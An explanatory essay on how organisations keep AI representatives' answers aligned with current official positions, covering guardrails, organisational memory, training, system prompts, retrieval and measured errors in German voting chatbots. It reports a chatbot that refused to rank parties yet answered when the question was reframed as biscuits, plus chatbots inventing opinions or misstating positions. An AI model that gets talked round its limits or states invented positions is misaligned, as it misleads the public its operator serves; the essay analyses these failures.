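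The Washington Post's reporter had several conversations with AI Mark and found no missteps, only answers that were "clunky and evasive at times". In Miller's *Mark Sewards, a British politician made an AI clone of himself*, the system answers a question about Palestinian statehood with careful support for a two-state solution but doesn't say when Britain might recognize the state, although the Prime Minister had just announced that Britain would do so in September unless Israel met certain conditions. Three newsrooms tried AI Mark at around the time of its launch. One found an invented opinion, another found a contradiction, and the third found no missteps, so a handful of conversations is evidently too few to judge such a system.

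Sewards then tightened the guardrails, which left AI Mark barely able to converse. Guardrails trade off against usefulness because the ability that lets a language model explain a pothole repair in the caller's own terms also lets it write a dating profile, and a rule that blocks the profile can easily get in the way of the explanation. Rules also miss rephrased questions that a press officer would recognize. AI Mark refused to rank the political parties by "vibes", but it gave a verdict on them when asked which biscuit each party resembled. It said Labour was a Rich Tea and Reform UK a plain digestive, which it called "straightforward but can be polarizing".

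The guardrails sometimes worked. One person in Ukraine tried in long conversations to get AI Mark to back a repressive regime, and never succeeded. AI Mark also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A current model would probably keep to its permitted subjects better without losing the ability to converse, so Sewards's experience doesn't show how steep that trade-off is today. But even a better model could not have known his view on Iraq, because he had never given one.

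Sewards read every transcript, which served much the same purpose as Stanley's rule that an official who has talked to a journalist alone must report what they said. But the reading took up the time that AI Mark might have saved him.

### What carries over to AI

Approved wording carries over well to AI representatives. A Q&A pack is already close to what they need, but someone has to add dates and owners to the answers before it can serve as a position register, a maintained list of official positions.

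Abstention also carries over to AI, provided that the institution writes the reply. "Mark has not taken a public position on the Iraq war" would have been accurate and more helpful than a refusal to discuss the war. The abstention also has to be the same for everyone, and America.gov's refusals were not.

Escalation works if a person answers at the other end. AI Mark took messages for Sewards's office when it could not help. In a press office, once the director has settled a question, the press officer can also give that answer to the next caller. With an AI representative, someone has to add the answer to its material, or the same question will be escalated every time it comes up.

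Other parts of message discipline depend on the spokesperson being human. A press officer who is told that the official position has changed remembers the new one and understands that it replaces the old. A language model does not retain a briefing from one conversation to the next, so the operator has to supply the current position each time, and the old one may still be part of what the model learned in training.

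A press officer also knows who is calling and what that newspaper printed yesterday, which makes it easier to spot a question meant as a trap. An AI representative usually has only the words of the question. A press officer who embarrasses the minister may lose the job, but nobody can sanction a language model, as Butlin and Viebahn pointed out in another context.

An AI representative can also answer thousands of people at once, each in private. When Shelley answered Elsner, every journalist in the room heard the same reply. "AI Steve", an AI persona that stood for Parliament in 2024 through the chairman of Neural Voice, was advertised as able to talk to 45,000 constituents at the same time. If each asked one question, and one answer in a thousand departed from the official position, 45 people would be misinformed. The institution might not find out until one of them posted the answer online.

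### The cost of evasive answers

An institution worried about those 45 answers can make its representative more evasive, but people with real questions then get less help. When asked which issues mattered most to Sewards's constituents, AI Mark replied that it did not have that information in its knowledge base. A PC Gamer reviewer could not find out what Sewards thought about the harm AI was doing to education. Victoria Honeyman, a politics lecturer at the University of Leeds, warned in the BBC's *MP becomes first to create himself as an AI bot* that people with distressing problems might be more upset by having to go through a bot, even briefly. AI Mark did answer some constituents' questions about potholes, street lighting and housing, and restricting it could have put those answers at risk.

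How much harm an evasive answer does depends on what the institution could have told the person. Sewards had no public position on Iraq, so declining to answer would have withheld nothing. But the government had announced its position on the recognition of Palestine, and a constituent who got no answer from AI Mark might well have asked a general chatbot instead. The chatbot's training data could easily predate the announcement, so the constituent may end up with an outdated position, which is the outcome the MP's office was trying to prevent.

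Suppose the Help Desk gets 1,000 bicycle questions in a month. With loose guardrails, it answers 950 correctly and 10 wrongly, and refers 40 to staff. With tight ones, it answers 600 correctly and 1 wrongly, and refers 399. Tightening prevents nine wrong answers but sends another 359 questions to people who may take a day to reply. Calder Bay should probably keep the loose guardrails, since a wrong answer about the bicycle charge costs a rider $2. A consular service that advises men who could face the draft should choose the tight ones and hire the staff to answer the referred questions.

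## How do organizations remember, revise and lose track of their positions?

Staff who take referred questions need to know the answer or where to look for it. Whether they can find it depends on organizational memory, which is the records, people, routines and structures through which an organization retains what it has decided and learned. In an influential 1991 account, James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson located this memory in individuals, culture, routines, structures and the physical workplace. They also included outside archives, which hold information about the organization but don't belong to it. Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories* gives former employees, government bodies and competitors as examples of such archives.

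Their list has no place for the organization's own files. Ackerman and Halverson, in *Considering an Organization’s Memory*, noticed the gap and assumed it was an oversight. It matters for an AI representative, because a knowledge base usually consists of little except files. With that store added, Calder Bay's memory of its bicycle charge might look like this:

| Store | What it holds about the charge | Does it reach the knowledge base? |
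|---|---|---|
| Individuals | The fares manager remembers the reason: loading bicycles was delaying departures | Only if someone writes it down |
| Culture | Crews think of Calder Bay as the cyclists' ferry and wave toddlers' bicycles through | No |
| Routines | Ticket machines charge $2, and crews check for a bicycle ticket at boarding | Rarely |
| Structures | Only the board may change fares | Perhaps, if someone thinks to add the by-laws |
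| Physical workplace | A sign on the pier gives the price | No |
| Internal files | The list of fares, the minutes, the press release, the 2019 web page | Yes |
| Outside archives | A cycling club's guide and old newspaper reports | No, but the model may have learned from them in training |

Organizations pass on the text of a position but leave out most of the reasons and informal exceptions that go with it. If a rider asks why bicycles now cost money, a Help Desk that has only the list of fares may produce a plausible reason that the board never gave. It also can't know that toddlers' bicycles go free. The exception is unofficial, but a parent who pays $2 and then sees another child's bicycle go free will feel misled.

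Organizations often have good reasons to keep what they know outside documents. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* recommends building lessons into work processes, so that employees read less and act more consistently. Calder Bay's ticket machines work this way, charging the right price whether or not anyone remembers the vote. But anyone who builds a knowledge base by collecting documents will miss whatever exists only as a machine setting.

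### A hotline for policy questions

Ackerman and Halverson spent 18 months studying a telephone hotline at a Silicon Valley company they call CyberCorp. Its agents answered employees' questions about benefits and personnel policy, much as the Help Desk answers riders' questions about fares. The agents had to start forming an answer within 45 to 60 seconds.

In one call, an employee named Michelle reported that the company's eye-care provider had no record of her coverage. The agent, Joan, checked a database that drew on payroll records and found that Michelle was covered. Joan had no routine for cases where the two companies' records disagreed, so she asked a senior colleague, who advised her to find out what the provider wanted and then refer the case to the benefits department. Joan then vaguely remembered an earlier case in which the provider had accepted the hotline's word, so she called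 the provider and persuaded it to accept that Michelle was covered. The call drew on nine separate sources of memory, including scrap paper, two people's recollections and several computer systems.

Joan did not search the company's online documents because a search might have returned dozens, and she had no time to read them. She also knew that hotline staff trusted the payroll-based database over the accounting department's. Presumably neither database recorded that preference, so an AI representative with access to both would have lacked the information to choose between them.

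Records also lose context when they move between departments. Payroll has to cut detail from its records before the hotline sees them, because the full versions would overwhelm the agents. Anyone who uses a record later must work out again what it means and how far to trust it. Whoever wrote Calder Bay's 2019 page knew that it described that year's fares, but a language model that retrieves the page gets only the sentence about free bicycles.

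### Whether "memory" is the right word

Ackerman and Halverson conclude that organizational memory does not exist in the sense the metaphor suggests. An organization is not a single entity that remembers things, and people have to build and maintain whatever memory it has.

*Ecologies of Memories* (Coraiola, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reviews 253 works from a tradition with a different objection. Its scholars reject the picture of memory as a set of storage bins, because groups inside and around an organization keep reconstructing its past and often disagree about it. Ferry crews might remember the years of free bicycles as a promise to cyclists, while the finance office might remember them as an expensive experiment, even if both groups agree on every date and price.

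Ackerman and Halverson still keep the concept, quoting Liam Bannon and Kari Kuutti's argument that so many researchers would not use a disputed term unless it covered issues worth discussing. That is a modest defence, but treating memory as storage seems adequate for some of what an AI representative needs. If Calder Bay stores a price of $2, it stays $2 however different groups interpret it. Storage works less well for the reason behind the price, because whoever writes that down for the knowledge base is choosing one group's version.

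The metaphor of an organization as a person is most misleading about change. A person who learns that a shop has moved will usually stop walking to the old address, but when an organization's board learns or decides something, the ticket machines, crews and website stay as they were until someone updates them.

### Forgetting as a fault and as a task

Bo Hedberg argued in a 1981 chapter, *How Organizations Learn and Unlearn*, that organizations keep some of what they learned after the people who learned it have left. Hedberg therefore thought that organizations had to unlearn, or discard obsolete and misleading knowledge, and that this was as important as learning. Starbuck (1996), in *Unlearning Ineffective or Obsolete Technologies*, added that people often have to unlearn what they think they know before they can learn something new.

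*Managing Organizational Forgetting*, by Pablo Martin de Holan, Nelson Phillips and Thomas Lawrence in MIT Sloan Management Review, combines this idea with research on accidental loss. It sorts forgetting by whether the organization intended it and whether the knowledge was new or entrenched. If Calder Bay's fares manager retires and nobody else knows why folding bicycles are exempt, that is memory decay. If the board settles a question and nobody records it in the minutes, that is a failure to capture new knowledge. If the company drops free travel from every page, sign and habit, that is unlearning. The fourth type, avoiding bad habits, means stopping new knowledge from taking hold, as Calder Bay would do if it told staff not to repeat the chief executive's remark that the charge would "probably be gone by summer".

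The evidence behind these categories is fairly thin. *Remembrance of Things Past?* (Martin de Holan and Phillips, 2004) draws on an exploratory study of several cases of international business alliances. The fieldwork was probably the same as in Martin de Holan's 2000 thesis, *The dynamics of knowledge in international strategic alliances*, which followed six hotels in Cuba over time. Five belonged to two international alliances and the sixth was Cuban-owned. Younger hotels concentrated on acquiring knowledge, while older ones worked continually to avoid losing it. Six hotels are too few to show how common each type of forgetting is, and their staff were learning to run hotels rather than keeping track of policies. The categories are still useful for describing what can go wrong.

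Researchers don't agree on the vocabulary either. Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, uses "forgetting" only for unintended loss and describes the study of it as still at an early stage.

Governments both forget their past and hold on to outdated rules. Pollitt (2000), in *Institutional Amnesia*, listed four ways in which public bodies lose touch with their past: they never record a decision, they lose the record, they cannot retrieve it quickly, or they could easily retrieve it but nobody thinks to look. A European Commission official told Pollitt that the Commission had plenty of archives on past analyses but staff had no time to consult them, and that because senior people constantly moved, some staff no longer knew the records existed. Pollitt also blamed frequent reorganizations, counting five major ones in Britain's National Health Service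 between 1982 and 1998. Pollitt observed, however, that many of these organizations find it very hard to drop rules that no longer serve them well.

Pollitt notes that some databases automatically delete old data when someone enters new data. If Calder Bay's fares database worked that way, the Help Desk could not tell a rider in May what the bicycle fare was in February. Calder Bay has to stop the Help Desk from presenting free travel as the current rule, but still keep a record that it once was the rule.

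### How fast knowledge decays

In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated how quickly American shipyards lost what they had learned from building Liberty ships, the cargo ships of the Second World War. They treated a yard's past production as a stock of experience that made later ships cheaper to build. According to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, they estimated that 15% to 25% of this stock disappeared each month. With that loss compounding monthly, a yard that stopped building would keep between 3% and 14% of its experience after a year.

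Thompson (2007) used primary sources from the US National Archives to control for changes in what the shipyards were building. The new estimates of forgetting were much smaller than earlier ones, and Thompson concluded that the true rate may well be zero. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* reports Thompson's range as 3% to 6% a month, which would leave 48% to 69% of the knowledge after a year.

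Other industries have produced similar disputes. Darr, Argote and Epple, in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, analysed weekly data from 36 pizza shops in Pennsylvania over a year and a half. The cost of making a pizza fell as the shops gained experience, but the value of that experience declined over time. Two economists who had worked at McDonnell Douglas asked whether aircraft manufacturing costs rise after an interruption because the organization forgets or because of other disruption. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes how they compared production costs before and after a strike. During a strike, assembly workers stay away, but supervisors and managers take their places on the line.

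Staff turnover did not explain the losses of knowledge that Argote, Beckman and Epple found in the shipyards. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used data on ambulance companies and their workers to separate the effects of turnover and skill decay. They found that both contributed to forgetting, so an organization can lose knowledge even if everyone stays.

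All these studies measure how well people do a job, so their rates don't apply to a written rule such as Calder Bay's $2 fare. Calder Bay may still lose what experienced staff know about the fare, such as why the board chose $2 and which awkward cases it discussed. The list of fares will look the same in ten years, and so will the 2019 page if nobody removes it. A knowledge base of old documents may therefore preserve the wording of every past position after the people who could explain those positions have left.

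### Why the old position survives

The board's vote changed the rule but nothing else in the table. Three different people had to reprogram the ticket machines, brief the crews, and replace the sign on the pier. The 2019 page belonged to a web team that may not have heard about the vote. Each of these jobs can fail without affecting the others, so Calder Bay can charge the right price at the pier and advertise the wrong one online.

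Calder Bay has no control over some stores. It can ask the cycling club to correct its guide, but it cannot make the club do so. The text a language model learned from is in effect another outside archive, and Calder Bay has even less influence over that.

Checking one source against another gives little protection if both are out of date. The Navy staff who gave Charles Richmond outdated advice about his pension also handed him a leaflet with the same outdated information, which would have made the advice more convincing. Similarly, the Help Desk might find free bicycle travel in the 2019 page, two old press releases and its own training, but the $2 charge in only one document.

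### Japan's parliamentary answers

When Japanese officials draft an answer to a question in the Diet, the national parliament, they check the minutes of past meetings to avoid contradicting earlier answers. Keyword search makes this slow. An official looking for answers about the government's use of AI may get too many results, add a word, get too few, and start again with a synonym. Officials usually have little time for this.

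Japan's Digital Agency, which runs government technology projects, offers officials an AI tool for this work. Digital Agency's *[Explanation of Government AI GENAI App] Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* goes through an example about the My Number Card, Japan's national identity card. An official types, in ordinary language, a question about whether a baby's card needs a photograph. The tool then

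1. extracts several keywords from the question and adds alternatives, such as "under 1 year old" for "baby",
2. searches the minutes with different combinations of those keywords,
3. lists the questions and answers it finds in order of relevance, with a score such as 90%, and
4. summarizes the main points.

The tool's conclusion in the example is that only babies under one year old can have a card without a photograph. Officials also use it to survey Diet discussions of broad subjects such as civil service reform.

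This is a sensible answer to two of Pollitt's four problems: records that staff can't reach quickly and records that nobody thinks of using. An official who joined the ministry last month can find an answer from years ago without knowing which words the minister used. It should also reduce the accidental contradictions that checking the minutes was meant to prevent.

But a relevant answer may be out of date. Suppose a minister had told the Diet that every card needs a photograph, and the government later exempted babies. Both answers concern babies, cards and photographs, so the older one could easily score as high as the newer. The Digital Agency's walkthrough has steps for searching, ranking and summarizing, but none for checking whether a later answer replaced an earlier one.

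The imbalance gets worse if the old position lasted a long time. Suppose ministers gave the same answer 20 times over ten years, then gave a new one last month. A tool that quotes all 21 answers from the minutes accurately will still return mostly superseded ones, and a summary of the results may present the new answer as an exception or leave it out. If an official drafts a minister's reply from that summary, the reply becomes the 21st record of the old position and makes the next search more lopsided.

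The duty to avoid inconsistency also puts some pressure on officials to repeat established answers, because anyone who departs from one must justify the change to colleagues and perhaps to the opposition. In Britain's infected-blood scandal, better search would have helped staff find the approved line, but it would not have shown them that the line was false.

Ministries still have reason to consult old answers. A government that has changed its mind ought to know what it used to tell parliament, if only so that it can admit the change. An official who reads the minutes can look at the dates and ask the responsible department whether anything is different now. That official is the main safeguard in the Japanese arrangement, because the tool only helps to prepare a draft. A member of the public who asks an AI representative the same question gets the summary directly and can't check it with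 the department.

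## How does the current position get into the model's answer?

The Help Desk can use only what Calder Bay or the model's developer has trained into the model or supplied as input. It cannot ask a colleague whether an old answer still holds, as an official drafting a minister's reply could.

Suppose Calder Bay used to keep lost property for 30 days, and its board extended this to 60 days, effective 1 June. A rider leaves a bag on a ferry on 3 June and asks on 10 July how long the company keeps lost items. If the Help Desk answers "30 days", the rider will give up on a bag that is still on the shelf.

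The new period can reach the answer by four routes:

| Route | When a change takes effect | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the position into the model | After new training, testing and release, which can take months | New examples and a new training run for every change | The model keeps giving the old position |
| Writing it in the system prompt | From the next conversation after someone edits the prompt | The model processes the whole text with every question | The model misses one instruction among many |
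| Retrieving it from a knowledge base | When the software has indexed the new document | Building and maintaining the search | The search returns the old text or misses an exception |
| Returning fixed approved text | As soon as someone replaces the text | Staff write a reply for each expected question | The question matches the wrong reply, or none |

### Training the position in

The Model Spec is OpenAI's official public position on how its models should behave, including whose instructions they should follow when two people's instructions conflict. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version organized around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The new version drops most of the guidance on style and calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates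 Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and noticed that the rule on controlling side effects had moved from "root" level to "user" level, so users can now explicitly override it.

Publishing the new text did not change the models that people were using that day, because a model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

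To get written rules into the parameters, developers need training examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this with safety rules for its o-series models, which reason in writing before they answer:

1. Developers train a model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They put the relevant rules in the system prompt, and a model writes reasoning and answers that refer to them.
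3. They delete the rules from these records and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall and apply rules it can no longer see.
4. They have the model answer more questions while a second model, which can see the rules, scores the answers. Training then reinforces whatever scored well.

If Calder Bay had trained the Help Desk this way in April, the third step would have taught it to answer "30 days" without looking anything up. From 1 June those examples would all be wrong. Someone would have to produce new ones, train the model again and test it before the Help Desk could answer "60 days".

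Examples can also leave the rule behind them unclear. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on identical chats about cheese, in which the speaker preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed such preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then favoured cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The chats fitted both explanations, so the documents determined which one each model learned. Similarly, a Help Desk given only examples about bags and umbrellas might answer that Calder Bay keeps everything, including passports, for 60 days.

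Explaining the rules therefore helps, but it adds to the work. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues trained on 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of explanatory documents before training on any examples. Anthropic also combines synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to train its Claude models on a constitution, its counterpart to the Model Spec.

Positions trained into a model are slow to change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the Spec to be up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. Training may lag behind a revision, can never cover every situation in which people use a model, and can teach things nobody intended.

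In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec, using 596 short test conversations. An AI model graded the conversations against the Spec as it stood in March. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against reading much into the absolute scores, because they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often such cases occur. They also point out that OpenAI had revised the Spec since training the older models. GPT-4o may therefore have lost some marks for following an earlier version.

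Automation can reduce the work of retraining. In Wang, Huang and colleagues' *SpecAlign* (2026), one model writes a question meant to provoke a violation of a set of rules, a second answers it, and a third judges the answer. If the answer breaks a rule, the software pairs it with a compliant one, and developers train on the pairs. The team tried this with ten sets of 8 to 13 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, with 277 to 720 pairs for each set. Average compliance rose from 0.73 to 0.80 in one small model and from 0.83 to 0.92 in another. Each revision of the rules still requires new pairs and another training run.

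Training works best for general habits that apply to questions no document covers, such as abstaining when there is no official position. It is a poor way to supply a number that a board can change at its next meeting.

### Writing it in the system prompt

At midnight on 1 June, someone at Calder Bay could change "30 days" to "60 days" in the system prompt, and the prompt for the next rider's conversation would contain the new period. The text would also be easy to inspect because it is all in one place.

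The drawback is that the model has to process the whole prompt for every question. If Calder Bay's positions fill 20,000 words and riders ask 1,000 questions a month, the model processes 20 million words of positions each month, nearly all of them irrelevant to the question being asked.

Models also don't follow long lists of rules perfectly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, gave 33 models about 20 rules at a time for jobs such as writing children's stories or planning trips. An answer scored zero if it broke any safety rule, and otherwise between 0.3 and 1 depending on how many of the other rules it followed. Most models averaged below 65%, and the best, GPT-5-chat, reached 82%. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 51% to 63% when it checked its reasoning against the rules before answering.

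These scores probably understate how well a current model would do at the Help Desk. Two-thirds of the test questions invited a safety violation, often in disguise, whereas most riders want their bags back. But the prompt can also cause errors. A prompt that several people have edited for two years may state the lost-property period in two places, and an editor may change only one. The model then receives both the old and new periods with equal authority. Calder Bay may also keep separate prompts for its website and its telephone line, and forget to update the telephone prompt.

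### Returning fixed approved text

Software can also match a question to one of a known set and return, word for word, a reply that a person has approved. The older keyword tools at US agencies worked roughly like this. A language model can now do the matching, so "I left my umbrella on the 8.15" gets the reply on lost property even though it contains neither "lost" nor "property".

A prewritten reply is the safest way to deliver a deliberately vague statement, because the model cannot paraphrase it. The reply takes effect as soon as someone saves it, and the institution knows exactly what users will read.

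A prewritten reply can still contradict the official position. If the software matches a question about a lost passport to the general reply on lost property, the rider will read "60 days" even if the police collect passports after seven. Calder Bay might also have separate replies for lost phones, lost keys and bags left on buses, each of which mentions the period, so someone has to find and change them all when the period changes. A reply also can't account for circumstances its author didn't think of, so staff must answer questions about those or leave them unanswered.

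### Retrieving it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is meant for an institution that has too many documents for a system prompt and gets too many different questions for fixed replies. The software searches the knowledge base when a question arrives and gives the model only the passages that seem relevant. A contradiction can enter at any of several stages between the document and the answer, so replacing a document may not be enough to update a position.

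The software first splits each document into passages. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) uses 947 documents on AI policy, split into 7,893 passages. In *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025), each passage contains at most 1,024 characters, or roughly 170 words. Splitting can separate a rule from its exception. For example, "We keep lost property for 60 days" may end one passage, and "Passports go to the police after seven days" may begin the next. If the search returns only the first, the model receives no sign of the exception. Splitting can also separate a rule from a heading that gives its start date, such as "From 1 June".

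Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things should get similar vectors. The software stores the vectors in an index, which it searches instead of the documents.

The index is a copy of the documents, so it can be out of date even when they are current. If Calder Bay edits its web page but nobody runs the indexing software again, the search will keep finding the 30-day version. If the software adds the new passages without deleting the old ones, the search will find both. It can also find the old period in other documents, such as a PDF leaflet or a list of frequently asked questions.

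To save work, an operator may reprocess only the passages that someone has edited. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) describes a one-word change to a document that required processing one passage instead of 200. But a passage that nobody edited may still depend on the old rule. For example, "We give unclaimed items to charity after a month" became wrong on 1 June even though its text stayed the same.

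### Why similarity cannot choose between 30 and 60 days

When a rider's question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software looks for the passages with the most similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

Here *q* is the question's vector and *d* is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one vector by the corresponding number in the other and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors means that only their directions affect the result, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

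A toy example with three numbers per text shows the difficulty. The first number stands for lost property, the second for time limits and the third for the size of any quantity in the text. The question "How long do you keep lost property?" contains no quantity, so its vector might be (2, 1, 0). The old rule might be (2, 1, 0.1) and the new one (2, 1, 0.2). The formula gives 0.999 for the old rule and 0.996 for the new. The old rule ranks first because its third number is closer to the question's zero, regardless of which rule is in force.

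Real vectors are much longer, and their numbers have no such labels. The 24 embedding models that Opitz and Michail tested in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) use between 384 and 4,096 numbers per text. Xu still expects a similar result when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", with both versions scoring almost equally against the question. Xu didn't measure this, but experiments on similar cases support it.

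In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two possible answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the models put the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Opitz and Michail found that the similarity embedding models assign to quantities depends more on shared characters than on size. In two widely used models, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters".

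Reversing a rule may barely change its score either. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two sentences about government grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when one sentence was changed to mean the opposite. A single pair proves little, but Calder Bay should not count on the search to separate "Bicycles travel free" from "Bicycles do not travel free".

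A better embedding model would not solve the lost-property problem. The shareholding question contained a clue, because 20% is over 15% and 5% is not. Both passages answer the rider's question, and nothing in it favours 60 over 30. Which passage applies depends on its validity period, which isn't part of the question's meaning.

Naming the right version in the question may not help much. Stuhlmann and colleagues asked an ordinary RAG system about a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. The system ranked the page for version 2.0 last of seven, because that version lacks the setting and the pages for later versions describe it. To fix this, they filter passages by version before comparing their meanings with the question, which works only if the institution has stored the version with each passage.

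Without such a filter, the search may also return more results from the old period than from the new one, as can happen with old answers in the Japanese minutes.

### From passages to an answer

Many systems add a reranking stage, in which a second model reads the question together with each of, say, the top 50 passages and picks the best five. This is slower than comparing vectors but usually better at judging relevance. When a rider asks about a passport, reranking can bring the passage about passports to the top. But the old 30-day passage is as relevant as the new one, so reranking may well keep it unless the passages show their dates and the reranker uses them.

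The language model then writes an answer from the question, the chosen passages and the system prompt. If these include both periods, it may pick the wrong one or merge them into "30 to 60 days". It may also drop the exception for passports when it shortens the text. If no passage covers the question, the model may answer from what it learned in training, and a model trained on Calder Bay's old website may give the 30 days stated there.

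Mathur and colleagues saw a related failure in their system for questions about AI policy. When a question concerned recent developments that were missing from the collection, the search often returned related but outdated documents, and the model could treat these as evidence and give a confident wrong answer. The search also sometimes returned passages from the wrong country, because governments borrow each other's wording. Calder Bay could have this problem with its bus and ferry rules.

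Training the search component on AI policy did not fix this. It raised a standard score for how high the first relevant passage ranks from 0.64 to as much as 0.75, but the accuracy score for answers written by the same language model fell from 0.605 to 0.580. That model was small, and a larger one might have made better use of the passages. GPT-5.4 scored 0.777 without searching any documents. Learning so much in training helps when a law has stayed the same, but it also gives a model more old positions to fall back on.

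Citations let a user check the answer, and they work best when the cited passage matches the official position. If the Help Desk answers "30 days" and links to the old leaflet, a careful rider who follows the link will find the same mistake. A link can also lead to a correct page that contradicts the answer, as Air Canada's did. Showing the source's date would help, at least for riders who know that the rule has changed.

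Some operators have another model check the answer before the user sees it. A common check is for faithfulness, meaning whether the retrieved passages support each claim. This check can catch an invented refund, but it would pass an outdated "30 days" if the retrieved passage also gives 30 days. To catch that mistake, the software would have to compare the answer with a record of which position is in force, such as a position register.

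Even a correct system can keep giving old answers if it stores them. Some operators cache replies, reusing stored answers to save time and money, as America.gov may do. If a rider asked about lost property at 11.30 p.m. on 31 May, a two-hour cache could repeat the old answer of "30 days" until 1.30 a.m. on 1 June. A cache with no time limit could repeat it indefinitely. Some caches also match questions by similarity, so they could answer "How long do you keep lost passports?" with the stored reply to "How long do you keep lost bags?", even though the correct answers differ.

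### How small errors add up

A RAG system can have a high success rate at every stage and still give a noticeable number of wrong answers. Suppose that the right text is in the index for 98% of questions, that the search finds it 97% of the time when it is there, and that the model follows it 97% of the time when the search finds it. These figures are illustrative, not measurements. The share of right answers is then

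0.98 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.92.

Out of 1,000 questions, the right text is missing for 20. The search misses it for another 29, and the model fails to follow it for 29 more. That leaves about 922 right answers. Improving the search alone from 97% to 99% would raise the share of right answers only to about 94%. For 99% of answers to be right, each of the three stages would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

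Multiplying rates measured separately assumes that the stages fail independently, meaning that a question that fails at one stage is no more likely than any other to fail at the next. It also counts every failure as a wrong answer, although a model that doesn't receive the right text may abstain or answer correctly from its training.

The stages probably don't fail independently when a position has just changed. The new text is more likely to be missing from the index, older copies outnumber it in the search, and the model's training favours the old version. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions concern recent changes, and each stage succeeds for only 80% of them. Only about half of those 50 answers would be right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), but the overall figure would fall only from 92% to 90%. Calder Bay might not notice from that average that the Help Desk was giving the wrong answer to half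 the riders who asked about lost property.

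## How often do grounded systems misstate a position that has not changed?

The success rates in that calculation were made up, and few have been measured. One set of measured rates comes from Germany, where voters in the federal election of 23 February 2025 could ask two new AI tools, Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE, where the parties stood. Both used RAG to search the parties' election programmes. Shortly before the vote, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, compared the tools' answers with the parties' own. The parties had written the programmes for that election, so outdated documents probably explain few of the errors.

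### Two German voting tools

The comparison used the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire that Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes before major elections. The agency sends each party a list of statements, and the party replies "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" to each and may add a short explanation. Each reply is an official position because the party adopted it for publication in answer to an exactly worded statement. The 2025 edition had 38 statements.

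Dormuth and colleagues put every statement to Wahl.Chat for five parties, in two phrasings. One asked whether the party agreed with the statement, rejected it or was neutral, and the other asked only whether the party agreed or not. Of the 380 answers, 25% differed from the party's own reply. In 21 answers (5.53%), Wahl.Chat gave the opposite of the party's position. In the other 74 or so that differed, it reported a stance for a party that had called itself neutral, or neutrality for a party that had taken a side. It did worst on the Greens, with 32% of answers differing, and best on the far-right AfD, with 21%.

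WAHLWEISE did much worse on the same test, with 54% of its answers differing from the parties' replies. But the researchers counted its refusals, and its replies that it lacked context, as "neutral". For example, the tool's filter blocked the statement on abortion for all five parties, and each refusal counted as an error unless the party was neutral. Since neither kind of reply contradicts a party's position, the 54% figure overstates how often WAHLWEISE contradicted a party.

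The wording of the question also had a large effect on WAHLWEISE. For 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, the tool's answer changed from agreement or neutrality under the first phrasing to disagreement under the second. No answer changed in the other direction. In 84 of the 99 cases the first answer was "neutral", which makes the change less serious, because a neutral party can truthfully be said not to agree. In the other 15, the answer changed from saying that the party agreed to saying that it did not.

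### How Wahl.Chat got the FDP wrong

One statement was that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. The FDP, a pro-business liberal party, agreed. Wahl.Chat replied that the FDP favoured innovative, climate-friendly heating, stressed openness to technology and relied on carbon trading. It then said "it can be inferred" from this that the party might oppose heating systems that used only fossil fuels.

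The description of the FDP's policy may well have been accurate, but the conclusion drawn from it was mistaken, because a party can want cleaner heating and still think people should be free to buy a gas boiler. German politicians often describe leaving that choice to the owner as "openness to technology", so the material contained some evidence for the opposite conclusion.

Under the second phrasing, Wahl.Chat put "No" before the same explanation. The explanation still contained the words "could be opposed", but a voter who wanted a quick answer would have read only the "No".

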